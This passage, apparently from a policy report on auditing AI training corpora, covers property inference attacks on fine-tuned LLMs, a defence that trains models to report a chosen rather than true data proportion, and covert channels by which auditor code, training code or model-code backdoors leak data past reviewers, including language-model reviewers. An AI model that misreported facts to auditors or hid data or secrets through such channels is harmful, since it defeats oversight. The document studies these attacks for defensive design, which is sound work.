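More recent work tries to infer the makeup of the training data from a model's own output. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) studies models that a company has trained further on its own specialised data. The data came from ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. The confidential properties were the share of female patients and the shares of conversations about mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%).

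In the simpler of the two attacks, the attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and has it generate many continuations. The attacker labels each continuation, for instance by the patient's sex, and averages the labels. In the other attack, the attacker trains a set of models on similar data with known proportions, records how often each model uses certain words, and fits a formula that predicts the proportion from those word frequencies. The attacker then applies the formula to the target model to estimate the proportion in its training data.

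The simple attack worked well when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation, or when the secret appeared in both the questions and the answers. The word-frequency attack did better when the model had learned only to answer and the secret was mainly in the patients' questions. That attack assumes the attacker knows the training procedure and the size of the dataset, and has other data that differs from the target's only in the proportion being estimated. A rival could rarely meet those conditions for a whole training corpus.

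Huang and colleagues also explain that an attacker can't reliably estimate what a corpus contains by extracting memorised passages and counting them, because the passages a model repeats are usually a biased sample of its training data. A count over the corpus itself doesn't have this bias, so one approved query can give a rival a better estimate than an elaborate attack on the model.

A year later, the same group proposed a defence that trains the finished model to produce a chosen proportion instead of the true one (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*). In one version, the model writes a batch of continuations. If too few of them describe female patients, the training rewards those that do, and if too many do, it rewards the others. Training stops when the proportion is close to the target, which might be a figure that is already public.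 In tests on two medical datasets, the defence reduced what attackers could learn while keeping most of the models' usefulness.

The defence targets the simpler attack, and Huang and colleagues accept that no single adjustment is likely to work against every kind of attack. The defence also leaves the corpus unchanged, so a count of the real records would still give the true proportion, which is awkward for developers but useful to auditors. An auditor who can query only the finished model might measure the proportion of female patients and get the number the developer chose. Widespread use of this defence would therefore strengthen the case for letting auditors query the corpus.

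### Protecting one chosen fact

Two formal definitions address facts about the whole dataset. Attribute privacy keeps the inequality from differential privacy but changes what it compares. Instead of two corpora that differ in one record, it compares two possible values of the secret, such as 30% code and 40% code:

Pr[the answer is in *S*, if the share is 30%] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the answer is in *S*, if the share is 40%],

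and the same with the two shares exchanged. An attacker who sees the answer then has little evidence for one share over the other.

The noise needed to hide a developer's choice depends on how closely the auditor's question relates to that choice. Suppose code files average 600 words and all other documents average 1,000. If 30% of the corpus is code, the average document has 880 words, and if 40% is code, it has 840. An auditor who learns only the exact average length can therefore work out the share of code. Hiding whether that share is 30% or 40% at ε = 1 takes noise with a scale of 40 words, which puts the answer within about 120 words of the true average 95% of the time. By comparison, if no document is longer than 100,000 words, hiding a single document takes noise with a scale of only about a hundred-thousandth of a word.

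An average that may be off by 120 words could still be accurate enough for some audits. The developer also has to know how the secret relates to everything else the auditor might ask about, which differential privacy does not require. If the developer assumes that code files and other documents have similar lengths, it will add too little noise, and the guarantee will not hold.

Summary statistic privacy instead measures how likely an attacker is to guess the secret to within some tolerance, and how far the released data must depart from the truth to keep that chance low. The simplest method is to release only a band that contains the true value. The table assumes that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the release, that the attacker wants to guess to within one percentage point, and that readers treat the middle of the band as the answer.

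| Width of each band | Largest error in the released share | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 100% |
| 5 points | 2.5 points | 40% |
| 10 points | 5 points | 20% |
| 20 points | 10 points | 10% |
| Nothing released | | 2% |

Halving the attacker's chance doubles the largest error. The developer must also use the same bands for everyone. Otherwise, if the true share is 31%, one auditor might learn that it lies between 30% and 40%, and another that it lies between 28% and 35%. Together they would know that it lies between 30% and 35%.

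Neither definition can help an auditor who needs the protected fact itself, so the developer has to choose between protecting that fact and disclosing it. If an auditor has to know the share of code to within a point, a successful audit reveals the same information as a successful attack. Under attribute privacy, a direct answer that hid the difference between 30% and 40% at ε = 1 would need noise with a scale of 10 points, so a true share of 30% could be reported as anything from 0 to 60%.

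The auditor may not need the exact figure, though. To check a rule that no more than 5% of a corpus may come from a certain source, the auditor only needs to know whether the share exceeds 5%. If the developer has already said publicly that it complies, competitors learn only that the statement is true when it truthfully answers "yes".

### Where the law draws the line

Transparency laws mostly require developers to disclose what their training data contains, but not the exact quantities.

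The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Companies must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. They state the total amount of text only in very wide ranges, one of which runs from a billion tokens to ten trillion. Companies do not have to report the share that each website contributed. But the list shows that each domain on it supplied at least as much content as any domain left out, which is the same kind of clue as an ordered list of merges.

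California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary that covers 12 topics. According to Popular AI, these include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether and why it cleaned the data, and when it collected the data. Developers may give ranges and estimates for the size of changing datasets. Developers must therefore now publish something close to the cut-off that Debenedetti and colleagues had to infer for Copilot.

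The published summaries are vague. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator could learn from such a summary where to look, but not whether a particular drawing was in the corpus, and a competitor would learn about as little.

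In March 2026, in the latest ruling on xAI's challenge, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) details his reasons. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but a company that claims a trade secret has to describe it precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

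xAI came closer with its free-speech argument. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, but a company needs to show more than that to suspend a law before trial. He also found it hard to believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about training data. The case in his court is on hold during the appeal, and developers must comply in the meantime. At the appeal hearing in November, Popular AI reports, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

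### What a competitor could use

xAI made its fullest case about competition in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It gives legal data as an example. Most developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office. A rival that learned of a less obvious source could immediately go and get it. xAI makes similar arguments about the size of its datasets, the balance between public and private sources, the mixture of text, images and audio, and its cleaning methods, which would show rivals what data it thinks improves a model.

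Supporters of the law compare the summaries to the list of ingredients on a food packet. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, notes that the law does not require developers to disclose the datasets themselves or source code. It argues that developers already publish similar information when they release new models, and that xAI posted a summary and showed no sign of the economic ruin that the company had predicted. The brief also gives examples of who needs the information, such as a hospital that must follow privacy law or a parent worried about models trained on images of child abuse.

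Other supporters stress what secrecy can hide. A brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) argues that undisclosed data may contain personal information, illegal material or the answers to the tests used to evaluate a model. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the companies that build these systems now control what the public can find out about them.

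The comparison with food works well for the vague summaries that developers have published, and it also shows how additional queries become dangerous. American food labels list ingredients in order of weight, so a reader knows that the fifth ingredient makes up no more than a fifth of the product. Nobody could reproduce the product from that alone, but someone who could also ask seven yes-or-no questions about each ingredient could work out most of the recipe.

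Some answers would help a rival more than others. The name of a data source the rival had overlooked is probably the most useful, because the rival can act on it the same day. The exact data mixture could save a rival some expensive experiments, though the best mixture may differ for a company with different data. A collection date would help little, since California requires developers to publish the collection period.

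Who receives the answer also matters. xAI argues that training data deserves protection, and cites a court order that restricts who may see such data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The order suggests that the data is valuable, but it also shows that a developer can disclose secrets to a few people who are legally bound to keep them, without revealing them to its rivals. An audit can work the same way, with the auditor receiving exact proportions and the public receiving only a conclusion. How well this protects the developer's training recipe depends on how far the auditor can be trusted.

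## Hidden channels in code that has passed review

A dishonest auditor can submit a program that answers the approved question correctly and also passes on a secret. The program might put the secret in the last digits of the answer, or run longer when the corpus contains a certain document.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The program has to read the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that none of the data can reach the program's owner through it. Lampson calls this the confinement problem. In an audit, the developer is the customer and the auditor owns the program.

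A leak is harder to notice than a faulty result because it usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers can show them as evidence.

A program can leak data through obvious routes, such as writing to a file that its owner can open, and an operating system can block these. Other routes have a legitimate use. The program's owner has to see the bill, for example, so the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimates that a strict format for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also send data by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which affects the speed of other programs running at the same time. Lampson called this kind of route, which nobody meant to carry information, a covert channel. A program can send a message reliably through even a very noisy covert channel if it sends slowly enough.

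The simplest defence is to cut the program off from everything else, but this is impractical because every program depends on the operating system. Lampson proposed instead that the customer should decide what goes into each channel. The customer would work out the bill in advance from a price list, and the operating system would slow the program down to match a running time the customer had set. This can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how much each channel can carry.

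### What each channel can carry

A hidden channel carries at most log2(*N*) bits per run, where *N* is the number of outcomes the auditor can tell apart. This is the same arithmetic used earlier for yes-or-no answers.

| Channel | Example | Outcomes | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of an answer | A share between 0 and 1, given to six decimal places | 1,000,001 | 20 bits |
| Order of a list | A table of 20 categories, in any order | 2.4 × 10^18 | 61 bits |
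| Running time | A run of up to an hour, timed to the second | 3,600 | 12 bits |
| Failure | The program finishes or crashes | 2 | 1 bit |
| Shared budget | The remaining privacy budget, shown as a whole percentage | 101 | 7 bits |

An honest answer uses part of this capacity. If the auditor needs a share only to the nearest percentage point, the first two decimal places carry the answer, and the other four could carry about 13 bits of other data. A reviewer would probably take the extra digits for ordinary precision. The order of the categories in a table is even easier to overlook, and with 20 categories it could encode two complete social security numbers.

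The limit on yes-or-no answers discussed earlier doesn't cover running times, crashes or changes in the budget, so a developer who relies on it has to close those channels separately. Slowing them is not enough, because even one bit can reveal something private about a person.

### Timing and budget leaks in PINQ and Airavat

Two research systems, PINQ and Airavat, let outsiders run their own programs on private data under differential privacy. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (2021) describes this as "effectively giving the analyst a Turing machine as an attack surface", meaning that an attacker could use anything a computer can do. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) showed that attackers could bypass both the noise and the privacy budget.

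The first weakness was running time. A program could always return zero but take much longer when it found a particular person's record. The noise covered only the output, so anyone who could time the program could tell whether the record was there.

The second channel was shared memory. A program in PINQ could store the fact that it had found its target and then change its result for every later record. One person's record could therefore shift the total by far more than the noise could hide.

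PINQ also calculated how much of the privacy budget a program used while the program ran. A program could use extra budget when it found its target, and the attacker could see this from the amount left. Airavat avoided this by deducting the budget before the program ran. But it rejected any program that tried to share memory between records and told the user, so a program could use the rejection as a signal.

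Airavat's designers knew about the timing channel and said that it carried very little information. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this may be good enough for users who are careless but not malicious. Many auditors could fit that description, but the channel's low capacity gives no protection against an auditor working for a competitor.

Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz to close these channels. Users write queries in a small language that has no shared memory, and Fuzz works out the privacy loss before running anything. It also gives the program a fixed time for each record, and waits if the program finishes early. If the program runs over, Fuzz stops work on that record and uses a default value that the user chose in advance. Stopping the whole query would reveal that something unusual had happened, but a default value for one record is safe because the noise already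 covers any value that record could contribute.

The team tested Fuzz with programs designed to leak whether one target record was present.

| Attack | Unprotected, target absent | Unprotected, target present | Fuzz, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay, web log | 0.318 s | 1.621 s | 1.101 s |
| Heavy memory use, web log | 0.317 s | 1.961 s | 1.101 s |
| Early finish, web log | 26.384 s | 26.378 s | 1.101 s |
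| Extra delay, census data | 0.897 s | 2.168 s | 2.404 s |

Under Fuzz, the target's presence in the data changed the running time by less than a microsecond, but queries ran more slowly. Three non-malicious queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long as they would have without protection, and the slowest took 12.7 seconds for 10,000 records. An auditor who expects to wait days for approval would hardly notice such a slowdown on a corpus of 200,000 documents.

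If a query spends a fixed time on each record, its total running time reveals the number of records. That may be harmless for a hospital database, but xAI treats the size of its datasets as a trade secret. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) addresses the harder problem of preventing leaks through running time when the number of records is also secret.

*On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, by Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, describes a timing leak in the part of Fuzz that adds up the results, which the designers had trusted. Some processors are much slower at arithmetic on numbers extremely close to zero. On one chip, a multiplication that normally took 4 cycles took more than 200. A query that exploited this could make one record in a million add 0.18 seconds to a run of about 50 seconds. Repeated runs of a harmless query differed by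 only 0.009 seconds, so the delay was easy to see.

Andrysco and colleagues wrote an arithmetic library whose operations each take a fixed time, but they could not guarantee that this would hold on future processors. Fuzz's designers specifically tried to prevent timing leaks and still missed one, so a developer who only reads an auditor's code is unlikely to find them all.

A developer can deal with timing more easily than Fuzz could, because an audit doesn't need instant answers. If staff release each day's results at the same hour and never disclose how long a program ran, the auditor can't measure even an hour-long delay. The developer also has to keep running times out of log files and computing bills.

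### Flaws in the noise

The channels in PINQ and Airavat required a malicious program. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found a leak that doesn't require malicious code, because it comes from the way computers generate noise.

Suppose a count is either 4,182 or 4,183, and the software adds random noise that is always an even number. If the released answer is odd, the true count must be 4,183. This holds even if the noise is in the millions.

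Real software contains a subtler version of this mistake. A computer stores fractional numbers with limited precision, so the usual method of generating Laplace noise can never produce certain values. As a result, which answers are impossible depends on the count to which the software adds the noise. If only one of two possible counts could have produced an answer, that answer rules out the other count.

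Mironov tried this with noise of scale one million, which should give an ε of one in a million and hide almost everything. A single answer still ruled out the wrong count nearly 40% of the time. All four general-purpose systems he examined were vulnerable, including PINQ, Airavat and Fuzz. In a test on PINQ, he recovered a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, which by PINQ's accounting used a total ε of less than one in a million.

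Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't solve the problem, because the true answer may have finer digits that still show through. Mironov instead adds the noise first and then rounds the result coarsely, in steps at least as large as the scale of the noise. He proved that this restores the guarantee with a very small increase in ε. The rounding adds less error than the typical size of the noise. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) describes another solution, using noise that takes only whole-number values, which suits the counts in an audit well.

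Similar mistakes have persisted. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, used the same kind of attack on Gaussian noise. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations. One library removed extreme values from the data but then ran its calculation on the original data. Another could switch off its noise under certain settings. A third ran two noisy steps but counted only one against the privacy budget, so the true ε was twice what it reported. The team stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more. But it found no violations in several other libraries, which suggests that careful teams can avoid these errors.

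A malicious programmer could weaken the noise on purpose. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) describes noise that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, looks like ordinary Gaussian noise to any practical statistical test. Someone with a secret key can nearly always tell which of two neighbouring databases produced the answer. The method depends on releasing many numbers at once, as in a large table. Testing the output would not expose it, so somebody has to inspect the source code or prove it correct. A developer can avoid this risk by choosing its own noise software instead of accepting the auditor's.

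### Data carried out inside a trained model

An auditor might ask to take away a small model trained on the corpus, such as one that recognises toxic documents. The model can hold far more hidden data than a table can, even though it looks like an aggregate because it summarises many records and contains only numbers.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated this with training code that a data owner runs in isolation. The person who supplied the code sees only the finished model, not the data or the training. In one test, a model that sorted messages by topic stored 70% of its 10,000 training documents as about 57 million bits of compressed text. It was as accurate as a model trained without the hidden channel. At 80 bits a session, the limit in Rowstron's system, an auditor would need about 700,000 sessions to extract as much.

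The attack works because a model's parameters have many more digits than its predictions need. The spare digits can carry hidden data, as they can in a percentage, but a model has millions of parameters while a percentage is a single number.

Letting people query a model without seeing its parameters offers some protection, but not enough. In another test, Song and colleagues hid training images in a model that only classified faces as male or female. They then rebuilt 17 recognisable faces by sending the model specially prepared inputs and collecting its one-bit answers.

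Newer attacks are harder to disrupt. The attack in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) survives compression of the model, which destroys data hidden by simpler methods. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes medical platforms that forbid researchers to export patients' scans but let them export trained models after a check. Its attack hides scans inside a working model in a form meant to withstand small changes to the model's weights.

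Institutions that check researchers' results before release have long experience with tables, but according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), they have only recently begun checking models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) offers software that runs simulated attacks on a model to test what it reveals. The software is useful for finding data that a model has memorised by accident, but it could easily miss text that someone has encrypted and hidden on purpose. In most audits the developer can avoid this problem by releasing only a few figures about the model, such as how many documents it flagged, instead of the model itself.

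### How well reviewers find deliberate flaws

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write short programs that looked harmless to a careful reader but secretly misbehaved. The 2015 round, held with the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, was about software for arms inspections. Inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is real, but its owner doesn't want to reveal the design. A program therefore compares the warhead's radiation with a reference measurement and outputs only yes or no. Entrants had to write a version that would accept a fake.

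This closely resembles an audit by yes-or-no answers, except that here the inspected party benefits from the flaw. The contest showed that a skilled programmer can hide a flaw in a small amount of code. It didn't measure how often reviewers would miss one, because the judges knew that every entry contained a trick.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* comes closer to measuring this, with a user study in which most participants failed to detect or question malicious training code. The study is small and its findings are preliminary. A developer's reviewer should do better, because they would be checking the code for attacks, while the participants were using it for a task.

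Automated checks can fail too. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) disguised malicious code as an ordinary part of a language model. The code captured secrets such as passwords from the training data, and neither standard scanning tools nor language-model reviewers caught it. According to the paper, a person who traced the data flow by hand might find it. Newer language models may do better.

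Even honest mistakes can remain for years in code that anyone can read. One of the problems that Cebere and colleagues found in the popular library Opacus had been public for more than two years without a fix. A hidden channel is presumably harder for reviewers to spot than a mistake, since its author is trying to conceal it. But reviewers in an audit can reject code merely because it is hard to understand. An honest auditor can rewrite a confusing program with little effort, and an attacker may struggle to hide anything in ten plain lines.

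### Why a clean run on mock data proves little

In OpenMined's process, the auditor tests each program on mock data before submitting it. This shows that the program works, but not that it will behave the same way on the corpus. In the tests of Fuzz, the program with the extra delay finished in a third of a second when its target was absent, so someone who had run it only on that data would have seen nothing wrong.

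Mock data will almost never contain the target by chance. If a program reacts to one particular nine-digit number and the mock data contain 10,000 random ones, the chance that the target is among them is 1 in 100,000. If the program reacts to a whole sentence, the chance is practically zero. The auditor also sees the mock data while writing the program, so they can choose a target that isn't there.

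Programs written without malicious intent can also behave differently on real data, which are messier than mock data. When Cebere and colleagues gave privacy libraries infinite values and entries that were not valid numbers, many libraries crashed or let the invalid values through to the final answer. Either outcome reveals that the data contain an unusual record.

Cebere and colleagues used a better test. They ran each program on two datasets that differed by one record, using the same random numbers both times, and looked for differences that should not exist. A developer could try something similar on the real corpus by removing one document at a time and checking whether the answer or the running time changes more than it should. If the program runs in one second, this would take a little over two days for 200,000 documents and more than 30 years of computing for a billion, though many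 machines could share the work. The test would also miss a program whose target appears in two identical documents, because removing either one would leave the other.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment solves the different problem of proving which program is running. As in Rowstron's system, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a step called attestation, and both sides check the fingerprint. This prevents the developer from substituting a program that gives more flattering answers and the auditor from replacing the approved code.

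The hardware will prove that the approved program ran even if that program has a hidden channel. In their attack, Song and colleagues assumed that training took place on a secure, isolated platform, and the data still left inside the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise says that when training runs on confidential hardware, only the finished model reveals the training data, but it can reveal a lot.

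The constant response time that Rowstron suggested would close the timing channel but make audits slow. At Rowstron's example of 20 minutes per answer, a typical audit of 36 questions would take 12 hours.

The signed fingerprint also verifies only the things it covers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes the security company's review of a system that summarises users' encrypted messages inside trusted execution environments on Meta's servers. The company found 28 problems before the launch, eight of them severe.

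In one case, the system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run their own code, and users' devices would still have accepted the fingerprint as valid. In another, the fingerprint didn't cover the files that tell the operating system what hardware it has, so false files could have given an attacker access to protected memory. Nothing in the attestation tied it to a particular connection either, so someone who broke into the system once could have reused an old attestation indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

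Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four before launch, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the faults to Meta's implementation rather than the basic idea of a trusted execution environment, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. If a company with Meta's resources needed outside experts to find these faults, a smaller developer setting up its first audit probably would too.

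### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | Spare digits, ordering, detailed error messages | Running time, and a false answer within the format | Less detailed results |
| Fixed running or release time | Differences in running time | Anything in the answer itself | Slower results |
| Restricted language | Shared memory, data-dependent budget costs | Flaws in the language's own software | Some analyses become difficult or impossible |
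| Rewriting by the developer | Channels hidden in the auditor's code | Whatever the honest answer reveals | Staff time, and the auditor must trust the new code |

A fixed output format is the easiest of these defenses to implement. The developer can round shares to whole percentage points, sort tables alphabetically and replace every error message with the same word. But even a program limited to one bit of output can use that bit to answer a different question from the approved one.

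Restricted languages can prevent this if they limit what a program may calculate as well as what it may output. Fuzz's language was expressive enough for three realistic analyses, each between 45 and 119 lines long. Cebere and colleagues recommend modern equivalents such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which build queries from tested parts and track the privacy loss. They also note that moving an existing system to such a language often means rewriting much of it. The attacks on Diffix showed that a restricted language can still leak data if it allows the wrong operations.

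If the auditor describes the question in plain words and the developer's staff write the program, no code from the auditor touches the corpus. This comes closest to Lampson's idea that the customer should control every channel. PINQ's designers had planned for a tool that would do the rewriting automatically by removing dangerous parts from submitted code, but they never supplied one, and Haeberlen and colleagues expected a reliable one to be hard to build. A person can rewrite a simple count quickly, but a complicated analysis could take days.

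Rewriting also shifts the opportunity to cheat from the auditor to the developer, who may have something to hide. The auditor can check that both versions give the same results on mock data, but the developer's program could behave differently on the real corpus for the same reasons the auditor's could. A trusted execution environment is more useful here, because it can prove that the developer ran the version the auditor read. The auditor then has to look for hidden flaws in the developer's code.

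## Rules for an audit query policy

No single defence prevents every kind of leak, so a developer needs a written policy that combines several rules. Each rule makes the auditor's work harder in some way, and some of the rules that protect people's privacy would also help a developer hide problems from the auditor.

### Why reviewers cannot judge each query alone

Health researchers have had to deal with combined answers for years. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, guidance for a platform on which researchers analyse NHS patients' health records, gives an example of two tables that look safe separately. These are the rows for people aged 21 to 30:

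| Table | With heart disease | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 20 |
| Men | 7 | 19 |

Subtracting one row from the other shows that the group includes only one woman and she has heart disease. A reviewer who saw only one of the tables would have had no reason to object under the platform's old rule, which withheld counts of 5 or fewer. OpenSAFELY now withholds counts of 7 or fewer, which would hide the 7 here but wouldn't prevent the same leak if the counts were 18 and 17.

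The old threshold also weakened another rule, which rounded all other counts to the nearest 5. Since the platform withheld a true count of 5, a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. With the new threshold, the smallest published number is 10, which could mean any count from 8 to 12.

The *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that OpenSAFELY made rounding compulsory because its staff could not compare each new result with everything already public. If two counts were 18 and 17, rounding to the nearest 5 would give 20 and 15, and readers would learn only that the difference was between 1 and 9.

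Rounding works well enough against a curious reader of a few tables, but not against an auditor who chooses the questions. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes a count by at most 2. With errors that small, an attacker with enough random counts can recover all but 1,024 of 200,000 secret bits, by the second Dinur-Nissim theorem. Rounding can also magnify a small change. If a count rises from 17 to 18, the published figure jumps from 15 to 20, and anyone who knows that only one record was added learns that the new record matched the query.

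OpenSAFELY may ask researchers who want to rerun a slightly altered study to wait until enough patients have moved between medical practices. Waiting would not help with a fixed training corpus.

### What existing schemes let out

OpenSAFELY relies mainly on checking results before releasing them. Researchers view their initial results inside a secure environment, remove anything risky and then request the release of only the results their project needs. Two trained checkers then review the request, according to OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server*. Neither the researchers nor the checkers can see the raw records. Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers usually get an answer within seven days.

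HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, lets researchers run programs on copyrighted books inside a "capsule", an isolated virtual computer. Ohio University Libraries' *Data Capsules* explains that the capsule can reach the internet in one mode and the books in the other, but never both at once. Under HathiTrust's *Data Capsule Terms of Use*, researchers must declare their purpose and expected outputs before they start.

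HathiTrust's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) allows the export of word counts, word sequences, lists of names and short excerpts, but sets no numerical limits. Reviewers ask whether someone could easily use the export to rebuild a substantial part of a book. Exports must be human-readable, which makes it harder to export a trained model with data hidden inside. A researcher could still write the model's parameters as text.

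HathiTrust's policy protects an author's expression but not facts, so it would not suit a corpus of private conversations. Gallé and Tealdi's reconstructions show that exporting word sequences can be risky even for books.

Courts in copyright cases have gone further and let the other side read the training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by three authors, the parties set out their terms in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The authors' lawyers and experts search the data on an offline computer in a secure room, using Python and common text-analysis tools. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't bring in phones or cameras. They may note which files they find but not copy the text into their notes.

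Inspectors who want to take text away save it in a folder for Anthropic to check. Anthropic has five business days to hand it over or object, and if they can't agree, a judge can decide. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying, and its lawyers should not read the inspectors' notes.

Futurism describes similar terms for authors suing OpenAI, including Sarah Silverman. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted those terms. In another case, a court ordered a developer to produce its training data and told the parties to file a security protocol under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

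| Scheme | Can the outsider read the records? | What leaves | Who checks it | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | No | Rounded counts above 7, and other statistics | The researcher, then two checkers | OpenSAFELY |
| HathiTrust | Short passages, to verify results | Counts, word sequences, short excerpts | Staff or software | HathiTrust |
| *Bartz* protocol | Yes | Notes, and reasonable portions of text | Anthropic | A judge |

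In all three schemes, people can explore the data inside the secure environment and take out only what they need. An auditor who works by remote query uses up part of a budget on every exploratory question, including those that lead nowhere. A developer could make the budget last longer by letting the auditor see intermediate results in a supervised room and counting only the results taken out, but it would then have to trust the auditor with everything they saw there.

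The schemes also identify their users and can punish them. The Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland (HBS, 2026) investigates any hidden data in a results file, such as text coloured to match its background. Researchers who hide data on purpose face sanctions, and their institutions may too. A contract with similar penalties would deter a professional auditor with a reputation to lose, but it would do little about a leak that nobody notices.

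### Choosing the limits

A developer should first list what it wants to protect, because different secrets need different rules. Noise can hide one document or one person's contributions, but facts about the whole corpus must be reported in wide bands or withheld. The list should also be specific, as the judge in xAI's case required of trade secrets; otherwise a developer could list "training data" as a secret and refuse every question.

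Privacy budgets suit counts over many records and bit caps suit yes-or-no answers, so the policy should apply both. It should also fix, before each query runs, how much of each limit the answer will use. The budget makes rare things hard to count, and the cap may stop an auditor from following up an unexpected result. Developers can make rare things easier to count by giving those queries more of the budget, since a broad question about the share of Spanish text needs far less of it than a search for 60 documents.

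Privacy losses add up across auditors, so all auditors need to share one ledger. It should record every answer, every refusal and any statistics the developer publishes itself. If the developer stores each noisy answer and gives it again when someone repeats the question, the repeat adds no privacy loss.

A developer could abuse a shared budget by inviting a friendly auditor to use it up on unimportant questions, then telling the next auditor that none was left. To prevent this, the policy should reserve part of the budget for regulators and for auditors the developer did not choose, and the developer should publish how much remains.

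Refusals should depend on the type of question rather than on the answer, which is the main idea of simulatable auditing. For example, the policy might allow auditors to ask whether any website supplies more than 5% of the corpus, but not to ask for a website's exact share. This rule will sometimes block a harmless question.

The policy should also fix the output format. Results should have no more digits than the audit needs and be released at a set hour, and every kind of failure should return the same one-word message. The developer's staff should write the final code when the question is simple enough. These rules make surprises in the data harder to report, since the auditor has to decide in advance what a useful answer would look like.

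Minimum counts vary widely. HIC's *Introduction*, for a Scottish research environment, gives a minimum of 5, while OpenSAFELY's is in effect 8. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets a minimum of 10 and also withholds zeros. In *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards*, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) adopts case-by-case assessment in place of a blanket ban on results about fewer than five people, because it wanted to balance privacy against usefulness.

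A rule like UK LLC's would prevent an auditor from reporting that a corpus contained no stolen medical records, which may be the most important finding of the audit. If the developer releases zeros but withholds counts from 1 to 7, a withheld answer reveals that the corpus contains at least one matching record. Revealing this is bad for a patient but useful in a search for illegal material. A developer that adds properly calibrated noise does not need a minimum count, because the noise already hides any one record.

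Reviewing also takes time. If an auditor asked 36 questions, the median in Rowstron's tests, and waited a week for each answer before choosing the next, the audit would take more than eight months. Approving families of questions in advance would save much of that time, because staff would have to check only the code and the result. The people who define the families should not know what the corpus contains, and the people who check results should be able to see the ledger as they work.

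### When confidentiality protects the developer

Rules that hide one person's conversation can also hide one dangerous document. With a minimum count of 10, nine copies of a stolen database look the same as one. Noise also obscures small counts when many queries share a privacy budget. For material where a single example matters, the policy should allow an exact yes-or-no answer and specify who investigates a yes, such as a regulator with the power to read the documents.

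Approval rights are a more serious problem, because a developer can use them to avoid embarrassment. Under the agreements for its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers chose their questions and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic also gave a brief reason for every result it withheld and later published the exact outputs the researchers had received.

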